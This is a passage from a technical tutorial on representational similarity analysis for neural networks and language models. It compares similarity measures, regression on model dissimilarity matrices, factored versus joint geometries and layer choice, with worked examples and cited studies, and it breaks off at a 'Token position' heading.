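The following example is the author's calculation, not a published result. It uses only red and blue circles and squares. The network represents colour at $+1$ or $-1$ on one axis and shape at $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ on a perpendicular axis. The predicted distance between two items is the number of features, colour and shape, on which they differ.

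| The pair differs in | Number of pairs | Predicted distance | Squared distance | Unsquared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour only | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| shape only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.24 |

**Pearson correlation** assumes that equal steps in the prediction correspond to equal steps in the measured distance. Here the means are $10/3$ for the squared distances and $4/3$ for the predictions. Over the six pairs, the products of the deviations sum to $10/3$, and the squared deviations sum to $52/3$ and $4/3$, so

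$$r = \frac{10/3}{\sqrt{(52/3)(4/3)}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{208}} = 0.69$$

With unsquared distances, the score is 0.65.

**Spearman correlation** replaces each value by its rank, giving tied values their average rank, then calculates the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The squared distances have ranks 3.5 (colour only), 1.5 (shape only) and 5.5 (both), and the predictions have ranks 2.5, 2.5 and 5.5. The result is 0.87 whether or not the distances are squared, because squaring does not change their order.

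Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations for brain data because the recording method may distort distances nonlinearly. This reason is weaker for an artificial network, whose activations the analyst can read directly. Ranks also hide how much longer one axis is than another. If the colour axis ran from $-10$ to $+10$, the Pearson score would fall to 0.50, but the Spearman score would stay at 0.87. The Spearman score would be 0.87 even if the colour axis were only 1% longer than the shape axis, but 1.00 if the axes were exactly equal.

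**Kendall's tau-a** takes every two entries of the RDM and checks whether the distances and the predictions put them in the same order. With $N$ entries,

$$\tau_A = \frac{\text{number in the same order} - \text{number in the opposite order}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Six entries give 15 comparisons. In eight of them, one pair of conditions differs in both factors and the other in only one, so their predicted distances differ. The measured distances are in the predicted order in all eight. The other seven comparisons are ties in the prediction and count as neither right nor wrong, so the score is $8/15 = 0.53$.

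For the full set of eight coloured shapes, the highest tau-a that any activations can reach is 0.51 against the mismatch count and 0.25 against the label matrix for naming shape. The analyst should report these maximums, since a reader who expects a perfect score to be 1 will misread the result.

Tau-a has the advantage of not rewarding a model for predicting ties. According to Nili and colleagues, Pearson, Spearman and other versions of Kendall's tau are more likely to score a simplified model with ties above the true one. For example, suppose a detailed model correctly predicts that colour counts for more than shape, so that pairs differing only in shape are closest, followed by pairs differing only in colour, then pairs differing in both. The label matrix for naming colour separates the shape-only pairs from the rest but treats the other four pairs as tied. If noise scrambles the measured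 order of those four, so that two of the detailed model's four extra comparisons are right and two are wrong, tau-a gives both models 0.53. Spearman gives the detailed model 0.72 and the label matrix 0.83. Tau-a is slow to compute for large matrices, but a variant of Spearman called rho-a treats ties in a similar way and is faster.

**Cosine similarity** between the two lists treats a distance of zero as meaningful. It gives 0.94 here, but a prediction that makes all six distances equal would still score 0.89. Distances are never negative, so even unrelated lists have a high cosine. Williams (2025) shows in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that the cosine cannot fall below one third for three points in a plane.

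### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. Its linear form is the cosine similarity between two centred Gram matrices. If $G$ is the Gram matrix of the activations and $S$ is the predicted one, such as the shared-factor matrix, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (HGH)_{ij}\,(HSH)_{ij}}{\lVert HGH \rVert\, \lVert HSH \rVert}$$

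As before, $H$ removes row and column means. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, including the diagonal.

In the example, the red circle's row of the centred activation Gram matrix contains 1.25 for itself, 0.75 for the red square, $-0.75$ for the blue circle and $-1.25$ for the blue square. The same row of the centred shared-factor matrix is 1, 0, 0 and $-1$. Multiplying the matching entries of the two rows and adding the results gives 2.5. The other three rows give the same total, so the numerator is 10. The norms of the two matrices are $\sqrt{17}$ and $\sqrt{8}$, so the score is $10/\sqrt{136} = 0.86$.

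For squared Euclidean distances, CKA equals the cosine similarity between the two centred RDMs, because $HGH = -\tfrac{1}{2}HDH$ and the factor of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ cancels. Williams proves this equivalence and extends it to nonlinear versions of CKA. Ordinary RSA with a Pearson correlation differs because it subtracts one overall mean from the entries above the diagonal, whereas CKA subtracts the mean of every row and column. CKA also includes the diagonal, which in a centred Gram matrix contains each condition's squared distance from the centroid.

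*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) derives the same measure from statistics. The distance between a red circle and a red square and the distance between the red circle and a blue circle both depend on the measurement of the red circle, so noise in that measurement affects both. If the noise is equal and independent and the true distances are zero, the errors in two such distances have a correlation of 0.25. Correcting for these correlations before taking a cosine gives linear CKA. In simulations based on three brain-imaging experiments, this kind of correction helped the researchers pick the true model more often.

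However, the scores need a different baseline. The example activations have a CKA of 0.70 with a prediction that all four conditions are equally far apart, so 0.86 is less impressive than it looks. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend comparing every model with this equal-distance prediction. CKA can therefore test the extreme joint geometry, for which a correlation is undefined.

| Measure | Score in the example | If both factors were equally strong | Example activations against equal distances |
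|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, squared distances | 0.69 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Pearson, unsquared distances | 0.65 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Spearman | 0.87 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Tau-a | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Cosine, squared distances | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

CKA also gives the most weight to directions with high variance, so standardising matters here too. In brain data from people looking at scenes, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that replacing Pearson with Spearman left the pattern of results across brain regions almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.99. Using CKA instead changed the pattern more, with a correlation of 0.91, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that ordinary CKA is also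 too high when there are few inputs, a bias discussed further in the section on choosing inputs.

Some evidence suggests that CKA reflects how networks behave. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) compared 19 vision models and found that linear CKA and Procrustes distance agreed best with similarities in the models' behaviour. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one cloud of points onto another. The study compared networks with each other, so it does not settle which measure is best for comparing a network with a known generative structure.

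### Cross-validated distances

Noise makes squared distances too large on average. Even if two conditions have exactly the same true activations, two noisy measurements of them will differ, and squaring turns every difference into a positive number. Cross-validation removes this bias by measuring the difference between the conditions twice, in independent sets of data, and multiplying the two results:

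$$\tilde D_{ij} = \left(x_i^{(1)} - x_j^{(1)}\right) \cdot \left(x_i^{(2)} - x_j^{(2)}\right)$$

The superscripts denote the two sets. The errors in the two sets are unrelated, so they cancel on average. With more than two sets, the analyst averages this product over all pairs of different sets. Some estimates will be negative. The analyst should keep them, because replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back.

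A deterministic network produces the same activations each time it receives the same input, so there is no noise to remove if each condition is a single input and the analyst only wants to describe those inputs. Noise arises when the analyst draws a sample of inputs for each condition and averages their activations. Suppose the program draws each shape in a random position, and the activations within each condition have a total variance of 2, summed over units. An average over $n$ drawings then has an error variance of $2/n$. With 100 drawings per condition, every squared distance is too large by $2/100 + 2/100 = 0.04$ on average, which doesn't affect a Pearson correlation because it is the same for every distance. If the red circle condition has only 10 drawings, squared distances to it are too large by $2/10 + 2/100 = 0.22$ on average, while the others are still too large by 0.04. Because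 this bias is uneven, no correlation can remove it, but cross-validation can.

Noise shared between conditions also biases some distances more than others. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no true differences, but with noise that correlated at 0.15 between neighbouring conditions. In about 77% of the simulations, Pearson correlations on ordinary distances favoured a model that grouped neighbours, whereas cosine similarity on cross-validated distances favoured each of two models half the time. The same could happen with a language model if only some conditions share sentence templates. To cross-validate, the analyst should split the data so that no template appears in both sets.

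Crossvalidated distance estimates are more variable than ordinary ones. Using two sets of data doubles the part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise, but the increase shrinks as the number of sets grows. Diedrichsen and colleagues found that ordinary distances with a Pearson correlation led to the right model more often when the noise was equal and independent and the models did not differ in their zero point.

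### A default choice

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) considers the choice among RSA, CKA and Procrustes measures still open, and argues that the set of conditions can matter more than the measure. It also describes how seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain-imaging data, used seventy different workflows, and reported different results. An analyst should therefore choose a measure before seeing any scores.

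For categorical factors, a good default is the Pearson correlation between the model RDM and the squared Euclidean distances between unscaled activations, using only the entries above the diagonal. Squared distances add over orthogonal factors just as mismatch counts do, and leaving the units unscaled keeps the result independent of how the network divides a factor among them. Pearson correlation is sensitive to differences in factor strength, which are largely lost in ranks, and is unaffected by a constant bias that noise adds to the distances. Tau-a is better if the hypothesis predicts only an order, and cross-validated distances are better if the conditions are averages over samples of unequal size or spread. Linear CKA, reported alongside the score for equal distances, is a useful second measure because it accounts for the dependence between distances that share a condition.

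## Deciding how many factors the prediction should contain

A model RDM that counts mismatches gives the same weight to every factor the analyst includes. Trying several predictions (colour alone, shape alone, both together) and keeping the one with the highest score can misidentify the factors a network represents, even when there is no noise.

### A one-factor prediction can beat the true one

This example uses the equal-strength and colour-stretched networks from the first section, with squared Euclidean distances and a Pearson correlation over the 28 pairs. Changing the shape adds 1 to the squared distance in both networks, while changing the colour adds 1 in the equal-strength network and 9 in the colour-stretched one. The author calculated the scores.

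| Prediction | Equal strength | Colour adds nine times as much |
|---|---|---|
| colour alone | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| shape alone | 0.35 | −0.28 |
| colour and shape, equal weights | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When colour and shape are equally strong, the two-factor prediction scores highest, as it should. When colour adds nine times as much as shape to the squared distance, the colour-only prediction scores highest and the shape-only prediction gets a negative score, although the network separates the four shapes exactly as well as before. The score is negative because pairs that share a shape are farther apart, on average, than pairs that don't. The four pairs that share a shape all differ in colour, so their squared distance is 9. The 24 pairs with different shapes average only 5.5, because half of them share a colour.

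The same problem arises when colour dominates less strongly. A prediction based on colour alone scores higher than the two-factor prediction once a change of colour adds more than twice as much squared distance as a change of shape, which only requires a colour axis about 1.4 times as long as the shape axis. An analyst who picks the best-scoring prediction would then wrongly report that the network has discarded shape.

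### Fitting a weight for each factor

The remedy is to give each factor its own model RDM and let a regression find the weights:

$$D_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{colour}}\, M^{\text{colour}}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{shape}}\, M^{\text{shape}}_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $M^{\text{colour}}_{ij}$ is 1 if the two conditions differ in colour and 0 otherwise, and likewise for shape. The last term is what the prediction misses. The design has three kinds of pair and the regression has three unknowns, so we can solve the example by hand. The squared distance is 10 for pairs that differ in both factors, 9 for pairs that differ only in colour, and 1 for pairs that differ only in shape. The colour weight is therefore $10 - 1 = 9$, the shape weight is $10 - 9 = 1$, and the intercept is $10 - 9 - 1 = 0$. The regression recovers the true strengths and fits all 28 distances exactly.

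This works only because squared distances add over orthogonal subspaces. With the unsquared distances, which are 3, 1 and 3.16, the same arithmetic gives weights of 2.16 for colour and 0.16 for shape, with an intercept of 0.84. Colour would then appear 13 times as strong as shape, although its axis is only three times as long.

The intercept absorbs any distance common to all pairs, such as the constant that noise adds. Leaving out the intercept can give weight to factors that are not there. If all 28 distances were 1, a regression without an intercept would give colour a weight of 0.4 and shape a weight of 0.8.

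Some analysts standardise every RDM before the regression, so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights then depend on the design as well as the network. For the network with equal strengths, the raw weights are 1 and 1, but the standardised weights are 1.00 for colour and 0.71 for shape. The shape weight is lower because only four of the 28 pairs share a shape, so the shape RDM varies less than the colour RDM. Raw weights are easier to interpret when asking how strongly the network represents each factor.

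**Non-negative regression** finds the best fit among weights that are zero or above. A subspace cannot reduce a squared distance, so if each factor has its own orthogonal subspace, no true weight is negative. Ordinary regression can still return negative weights, because of noise or because that assumption is wrong. For example, a network might group the drawings by their answer under the mixed rule from earlier, which is "yes" for red circles, red squares, blue triangles and blue stars. If the squared distance is 0 between drawings with the same answer and 1 between the others, ordinary regression gives colour a weight of −0.33 and shape a weight of −0.67. Non-negative regression sets both to zero.

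The zeros are easier to read than negative weights, but they hide evidence that the distances do not have the additive form the regression assumes. Non-negative weights also cannot average to zero across noisy networks, because when a factor's true weight is zero, noise can only push the estimate up. An analyst testing whether a factor's average weight is above zero should therefore use ordinary regression, though looking at both fits is useful in any case.

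**Unique variance** measures how much the fit depends on one factor. The analyst fits the regression with and without that factor and subtracts:

$$U_f = R^2_{\text{all factors}} - R^2_{\text{all except } f}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variance in the distances that the regression explains. In the example where colour adds nine times as much, colour has a unique variance of 0.92 and shape only 0.006, even though the regression recovers the shape weight exactly. With real data, noise could easily hide a contribution that small. The weight is the better measure of how far apart the network puts two shapes, while unique variance better reflects how much of the overall pattern depends on shape.

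With equal strengths, the unique variances are 0.88 for colour and 0.44 for shape. They add up to more than 1 because the two model RDMs have a negative correlation of −0.35, so each one explains more when the other is present. This may seem odd, because the design crosses every colour with every shape. Crossing makes the factors independent across conditions, but the analysis uses pairs of different conditions, and two different conditions that share a colour must differ in shape. If $p$ is the fraction of pairs that share a colour and $q$ the fraction that share a shape, the correlation is

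$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{p\,q}{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

In the example, $p = 3/7$ and $q = 1/7$. The correlation is −0.50 for two colours crossed with two shapes and −0.10 for ten colours crossed with ten shapes. It also approaches zero as the number of separate inputs per condition grows, because some pairs then match on both factors.

### Nested factors, irrelevant factors and interactions

Some factors cannot be crossed. Suppose the program draws red as scarlet or crimson, and blue as navy or sky blue. Shade is nested within colour, because two drawings with different colours always have different shades. Crossing the four shades with the four shapes gives 16 conditions, and the colour and shade RDMs correlate at 0.53. A network that treated the shades as four unrelated values, with no grouping into reds and blues, would therefore score 0.53 against the colour RDM.

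A regression with both the shade and colour RDMs separates their contributions. The shade weight is the squared distance between two shades of the same colour, and the colour weight is the extra squared distance between shades of different colours. For the network with unrelated shades, the colour weight is zero. *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory* (2025) used this approach on brain recordings of people sorting 30 line orientations into two categories. It fitted orientation and category RDMs together to estimate how much each contributed to a mixed signal.

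A factor may also vary in the data without being represented by the network. Including it in an unweighted count lowers the score, which is why the network that kept only colour scored 0.75 for shared factors. In a regression, its weight would be near zero. Leaving out a factor that the network does represent also lowers the score. Suppose each drawing has either a solid or a dashed border, and the network represents colour, shape and border with equal strength. Over the 16 conditions, a prediction based on colour and shape alone would score 0.73, although it describes both factors perfectly. The analyst can either add border to the regression or average the activations over the two borders before computing distances. Averaging removes the border completely here because every coloured shape appears equally often with each border.

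Interactions need their own RDM, because a sum of single-factor RDMs cannot describe them. Under the mixed rule, for example, changing the colour always changes the answer, but to "yes" for some shapes and to "no" for others. If we add an RDM that is 1 when two drawings have different answers, the regression gives it a weight of 1 and gives colour and shape weights of 0. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of factors, so the analyst should include only those that the task or the generative process suggests.

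The most general interaction gives each combination of colour and shape its own representation, as in the extreme joint geometry. With one input per condition, the RDM for this interaction is constant, so its effect cannot be separated from the intercept in the regression.

### Testing the weights on new conditions

Adding a predictor never lowers $R^2$ on the data used to fit the weights, so comparing a two-factor prediction with a five-factor one requires held-out data. Holding out random pairs does not make the test data independent of the training data. The distance between the red circle and the blue star, for example, depends on the activations for the red circle, which also affect six other distances that may remain in the training set.

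Holding out individual pairs can favour a predictor that is unrelated to the generative factors. In the previous section's example, the network's extra unit responded only to the red circle and added 9 to each of the red circle's seven squared distances. A predictor that is 1 for every pair containing the red circle would improve the predictions for held-out pairs, because the regression could learn the 9 from other red-circle pairs in the training set. Yet the predictor describes one odd drawing and has nothing to do with colour or shape. Holding out whole conditions removes this advantage, because the red circle is either in the training set, so no test pair contains it, or in the test set, so the regression cannot learn the predictor's weight.

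*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026) splits the conditions in this way. It uses non-negative least squares to combine people's judgements of how similar 100 natural scenes are, with one weight per participant, to predict the RDMs of brain recordings and neural networks. Each of ten splits puts 70 scenes in the training set and 30 in the test set, which gives 2,415 pairs for fitting and 435 for testing. The other 2,100 pairs, which have one scene in each set, are used for neither.

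The fitting set and the test set should both contain every kind of pair. With the coloured shapes, an analyst could fit the weights on circles and squares and test them on triangles and stars. Each set would contain four conditions and six pairs, two of each kind. This also tests whether the weights generalise to shapes that were not used to fit them, although six pairs are far too few for a reliable answer.

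### Several geometries for the same factors

After choosing the factors, a researcher must still decide how they fit together. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) studied a task in which the relevant factor changes with context. People saw pictures of trees with five levels of branch density and five levels of leaf density. The correct choice depended on branch density in one context and leaf density in the other. The 25 trees and two contexts made 50 conditions.

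The researchers trained small neural networks on a similar task in which a blob's horizontal and vertical position replaced branches and leaves. They built several model RDMs from the same three variables, the context and the two features. The grid model keeps both features in both contexts. The orthogonal and parallel models keep only the relevant feature in each context. The orthogonal model puts the two relevant features at right angles, while the parallel model lines them up so that stimuli with the same value for the choice match across contexts.

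For example, suppose the levels are numbered from −2 to 2 and only horizontal position matters in the current context. Two blobs at the same horizontal position but opposite ends of the vertical range then have a squared distance of 16 in the grid model and 0 in the orthogonal model. In the other context, their squared distance is 16 in both models. A regression with one weight per feature cannot express this difference because it would average over the two contexts.

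The geometry a network learned depended on the size of its random starting weights. The grid model fitted best when these weights were large, and the hidden layer then changed little during training and largely preserved the layout of the inputs. With small starting weights, the hidden layer learned to compress the irrelevant feature, and the orthogonal model fitted best. Both kinds of network could solve the task, so performance alone would not have shown which factors the hidden layer kept in each context.

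The squared distances in the grid and orthogonal RDMs have a correlation of 0.55 over the 1,225 pairs, so a network could score well against one because it followed the other. For brain recordings, Flesch and colleagues therefore entered seven model RDMs, including branch-only and leaf-only models, into one ordinary regression. The orthogonal model fitted best in regions of the frontal and parietal cortex, and the branch-only model fitted best in early visual cortex. The model RDMs contained unsquared distances, so the regression weights can be used to compare whole geometries but do not measure the strength of each feature.

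They also fitted a flexible version, which avoids choosing between extremes by using separate parameters for how much each feature shrinks, how far one context rotates relative to the other, and how far apart the contexts are. The neural networks compressed the irrelevant feature more when their starting weights were small, but rotation stayed close to zero whether the starting weights were small or large. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2023) uses the simpler regression approach for networks that learn one task after another. It fits the RDMs of each training run separately, so an analyst can see how much the regression weights vary between runs.

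### Sums and products of inner products

All of the regressions above assume a factored geometry, apart from the terms for interactions. A joint geometry has a different mathematical form, and the easiest way to see this is through inner products. Let $c_i$ be the vector for the colour of condition $i$, and $s_i$ the vector for its shape. In a factored geometry, the network places the two vectors in orthogonal subspaces, as if it wrote one after the other. The inner product of two conditions is then a sum:

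$$x_i \cdot x_j = c_i \cdot c_j + s_i \cdot s_j$$

In a joint geometry, the activation vector contains every product of a colour coordinate and a shape coordinate. This is the tensor product, written $x_i = c_i \otimes s_i$. The inner product becomes

$$x_i \cdot x_j = \sum_{k,l} (c_{ik}s_{il})(c_{jk}s_{jl}) = \Big(\sum_k c_{ik}c_{jk}\Big)\Big(\sum_l s_{il}s_{jl}\Big) = (c_i \cdot c_j)(s_i \cdot s_j)$$

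Now suppose both vectors are one-hot, with a 1 for the condition's value and 0 everywhere else. The sum is again the shared-factor matrix. The product is 1 only if both colour and shape match, so it is a label matrix with a separate label for each combination.

For the eight coloured shapes, the label matrix represents the extreme joint geometry. We can use linear CKA, but not a correlation, to compare a network with this matrix. A factored network with equal strengths has a CKA of 1.00 with the shared-factor matrix and 0.71 with the label matrix. The factored geometry also has fewer dimensions. Once we subtract the mean, it needs one dimension for the two colours and three for the four shapes, or four in total, while the joint geometry needs $2 \times 4 - 1 = 7$.

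The two geometries are easier to separate when the factors take graded values, as belief states do. If only the colour vector changes, the squared distance in the joint geometry is

$$\lVert c_i \otimes s - c_j \otimes s \rVert^2 = \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2\, \lVert s \rVert^2$$

Suppose a process has two hidden factors with two states each, and the belief about each factor is either certain, $(1, 0)$, or evenly split, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The same change in one factor then produces a larger or smaller distance depending on the state of the other.

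| Two contexts | Factored squared distance | Joint squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| certain of both; certain of the first only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| certain of the first only; certain of neither | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| certain of both; certain of neither | 1.00 | 0.75 |

In the factored geometry, the dissimilarity between the beliefs before and after losing certainty about one factor is always 0.50. In the joint geometry, it is half as large when the belief about the other factor is already split. An ordinary RSA could test for this difference without repeated inputs.

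### Five hidden factors in a transformer

The difference in dimensions between a joint geometry and a factored one grows rapidly with the number of factors. If factor $n$ has $d_n$ hidden states, its belief state has $d_n - 1$ free values, because the probabilities sum to 1. A factored geometry therefore needs $\sum_n (d_n - 1)$ dimensions, while a joint geometry needs $\left(\prod_n d_n\right) - 1$.

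*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to test which geometry transformers learn. The researchers ran five independent processes. Three were versions of Mess3, the three-state hidden Markov process described earlier, and two were Bloch Walk processes, whose belief states also have three coordinates but which no finite-state hidden Markov process can produce. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the researchers replaced the five symbols with a single token, giving $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ possible tokens. Nothing in the data indicated that each token stood for a combination. The factored geometry has $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions and the joint geometry has $3^5 - 1 = 242$.

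The main evidence comes from linear regression and principal component analysis (PCA), not RSA. The regression recovered the belief states of all five processes from the activations. This shows that the network tracks them, but the result is consistent with either geometry. PCA, which finds the directions with the most variance, showed that the activations needed about 100 dimensions to reach 95% of the variance before training and 11 after. The factored prediction was 10. The joint prediction was 135 rather than 242 because some of the joint geometry's 242 dimensions have little variance.

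A small total number of dimensions does not prove that each factor has its own subspace, so the researchers also varied one process at a time while holding the symbols of the other four fixed. They subtracted the mean for each fixed setting and used PCA to find the remaining dimensions. The five processes needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so their subspaces overlapped only slightly. During training, the two main directions for each process became nearly orthogonal to those of the other processes.

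The network in the main experiment had only 120 units per position, too few for the full joint geometry, so it might have used the factored geometry only to save space. The researchers therefore trained a network with 480 units, and it still used the factored geometry. Recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time, were less consistent. One with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions and one with 64 needed about 16, still far below the joint prediction.

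The factored geometry loses no information if each token updates the belief about every factor separately. This condition is weaker than full independence. When the researchers arranged the five processes in a chain, so that each depended on the output of those before it, the network still learned about 10 dimensions. Each token revealed every process's symbol, so the beliefs could still be updated separately.

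To break the condition, they gave each token a probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by a random one. A genuine token carries information about all five processes and a random one carries none, but the network cannot distinguish them. Its ideal beliefs about the processes therefore become correlated, and five separate belief states no longer fully describe them. At every noise level from 0 to 0.5, the networks first settled near 10 dimensions. They stayed close to that number when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly added dimensions as further training improved their predictions.

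The preprint interprets the early stage as an inductive bias toward factored representations, even when these predict less well. The conference abstract of *Transformers learn factored representations* reports only the gradual expansion when noise or dependencies break the structure. The experiment supports this narrower claim more firmly, since a network might also learn the separate factors first because they account for most of the improvement in its predictions.

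The experiment also cannot show whether the network represents beliefs or next-token predictions, because in these processes each factor's belief state corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next symbol.

An RSA version of the test would be straightforward. If $\eta_{n,i}$ is the belief state for factor $n$ in context $i$, the two model RDMs are

$$M^{\text{factored}}_{ij} = \sum_n w_n \lVert \eta_{n,i} - \eta_{n,j} \rVert^2$$

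$$M^{\text{joint}}_{ij} = \prod_n \lVert \eta_{n,i} \rVert^2 + \prod_n \lVert \eta_{n,j} \rVert^2 - 2\prod_n \eta_{n,i} \cdot \eta_{n,j}$$

The analyst can calculate both from the five small belief vectors, without writing out the 243 coordinates of the joint state. Fitting the weights $w_n$ would also show how strongly the network represents each process, which counting dimensions does not. As with any comparison of raw distances, the result would depend on which linear description of the belief states the analyst uses.

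### When the factors are unknown

If the analyst does not know the factors, or suspects that the network has found others, one option is to work backwards from the similarity matrix. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, approximate a matrix of similarities between $n$ inputs as

$$S \approx WW^{\top}, \qquad W \ge 0$$

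$W$ has one row for each input and $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. Each column is a dimension, and each entry measures how strongly an input belongs to that dimension. Because the entries cannot be negative, each dimension can only add to the similarity between inputs, which tends to make the dimensions easier to interpret.

The shared-factor matrix for the coloured shapes has an exact solution of this form. Its rows are the six-number lists that described the drawings earlier, with one column for each colour and one for each shape, so its rank is 6. No smaller rank works, because a dimension that included two drawings with nothing in common would give them a similarity above zero. Each dimension can therefore include only drawings that share a colour or only drawings that share a shape, and all six are needed. The same representation has two generative factors, four dimensions after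 centring, and six non-negative dimensions.

To choose the rank by cross-validation, the analyst hides some entries of $S$, fits $W$ to the rest for each candidate rank, and checks how well $WW^{\top}$ predicts the hidden entries. The best rank should give the smallest error on those entries, because a smaller rank misses structure and a larger one fits noise. *Using cross-validation to determine dimensionality in multidimensional scaling* (Richie and Verheyen) applies cross-validation to the related problem of placing items in a space so that their distances match a table of dissimilarities.

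Hiding entries at random, however, can favour ranks that are too large. If $S$ has a low rank, a modest number of its entries can determine all the rest, so the hidden entries are no longer an independent test. Mahner and colleagues deal with this by choosing a sparse set of entries at the start and running the whole cross-validation within it, so that the training entries never determine the hidden ones. In simulations, this found the true rank more accurately than two standard methods based on eigenvalues. The approach needs many inputs. For example, six dimensions for eight drawings require 48 values in $W$, but there are only 28 similarities between different drawings.

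**Choosing the similarity.** The factorisation needs non-negative similarities, which inner products may not provide if activations can be negative. For such data, Mahner and colleagues use a radial basis function, which turns a squared distance $d^2$ into the similarity $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. They set $\sigma$ to 0.4 times the median distance. This has an important side effect when the squared distance is a sum over factors:

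$$e^{-(d_{\text{colour}}^2 + d_{\text{shape}}^2)/2\sigma^2} = e^{-d_{\text{colour}}^2/2\sigma^2} \times e^{-d_{\text{shape}}^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The sum is now a product, which is the form of a joint geometry. For the network that represents colour and shape with equal strength, the median distance is 1. Drawings that share one factor get a similarity of 0.04, and those that share neither get 0.002. The matrix is almost the same as the label matrix for eight separate labels, so a factorisation would tend to find one dimension for each drawing, even though the network's geometry is perfectly factored. In this example, subtracting each squared distance from the largest one avoids the problem because it recovers the shared-factor matrix.

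The rank can differ from the number of generative factors for other reasons too. The network may ignore a factor, or represent it so weakly that noise hides it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) notes that features which vary little across the images contribute little to the similarity matrix. It also fixes the rank at 50 for every model to compare them, so the rank there is chosen rather than inferred from the data. Mahner and Hebart (2025), in *Similarity-based Representation Factorization for Understanding Representations in Minds, Brains and Machines*, also set the rank by hand in an earlier version of the method. A single dimension may also combine several properties. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used a related method to find 70 dimensions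 in the image classifier VGG-16, some of which mixed visual and semantic properties, such as being both green and organic.

Factorisation can also help test factors that the analyst already knows. Mahner and colleagues crossed four categorical factors, built the shared-factor matrix, and added noise. They then looked for each category in two ways: by correlating its own similarity matrix with the whole noisy matrix, as in RSA, and by finding the matching dimension in $W$. Factorisation detected the categories at higher noise levels, and its advantage was greatest for dimensions that contributed little variance. The same weakness in RSA gave shape its score of −0.28 earlier. However, the factorisation used the true rank, which an analyst would not normally know, and the RSA tested one category at a time. A regression with all the categories would have been a fairer comparison, since it also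 removes the influence of the other categories when testing each one.

Another approach starts from the activations and doesn't compute similarities. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a small transformer on a process with five hidden components and 432 tokens. Levinson then used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and grouped the directions that lay in the same small subspace. The method found all five components without using their true values, and its estimates of the belief states had an average $R^2$ of 0.61 on new data. Riechers and colleagues obtained near-perfect fits, but they supplied the true belief states to a regression, and their processes had only one component each.

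## Choosing the layer, token position and training checkpoint

A language model with 32 layers produces 320 activation vectors for a ten-token description, and researchers often save a hundred or more copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. Each choice of layer, token position and checkpoint gives a different activation RDM. The same model RDM can therefore score close to 1 for one choice and much lower for another, even with the same factors and measure.

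### Depth within the network

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the geometry of activations across the layers of 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,048 texts from the web, recorded the activations at the last token after every layer, and found each text's ten nearest neighbours. The neighbours changed with depth within a model. For a text about ice climbing, layers 10 and 30 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common. Layers at similar relative depths in different models tended to have similar neighbours. Layer 10 of Llama shared seven of its ten neighbours with layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, and layer 30 of Llama shared six with layer 40 of Gemma.

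An analyst could use this result to choose a layer in one model based on the layer chosen in another, but the layers match only roughly. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B is 31% of the way through its 32 layers, while layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B is 48% of the way through its 42. When Wolfram and Schein compared an 80-layer model with a 32-layer one, the early layers matched almost one to one, but many middle layers of the larger model matched only a few in the smaller. The layers on either side of the chosen one are therefore worth checking too.

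The analyst must also choose where to read the activations within a layer. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes one position at a time. Both add their output to the residual stream. If the output is at right angles to the stream, the squared distance between two inputs after the addition is the sum of their squared distances in the stream and in the output, as it was for colour and shape earlier.

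Suppose the stream already contains colour, with a squared distance of 9 between red and blue, and a component adds shape at right angles to colour, with a squared distance of 1 between any two shapes. The component's output scores 1.00 against the shape RDM. The stream after the addition has the same distances as the colour-stretched network from earlier, so it scores −0.28 against the same RDM.

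A component's output can also cancel part of the stream. If a component adds the exact opposite of the colour vector, its output has a perfect colour geometry even though adding it removes colour from the stream. The output's geometry therefore describes only what the component adds. To see what later layers receive, we need the geometry of the stream itself.

### Token position

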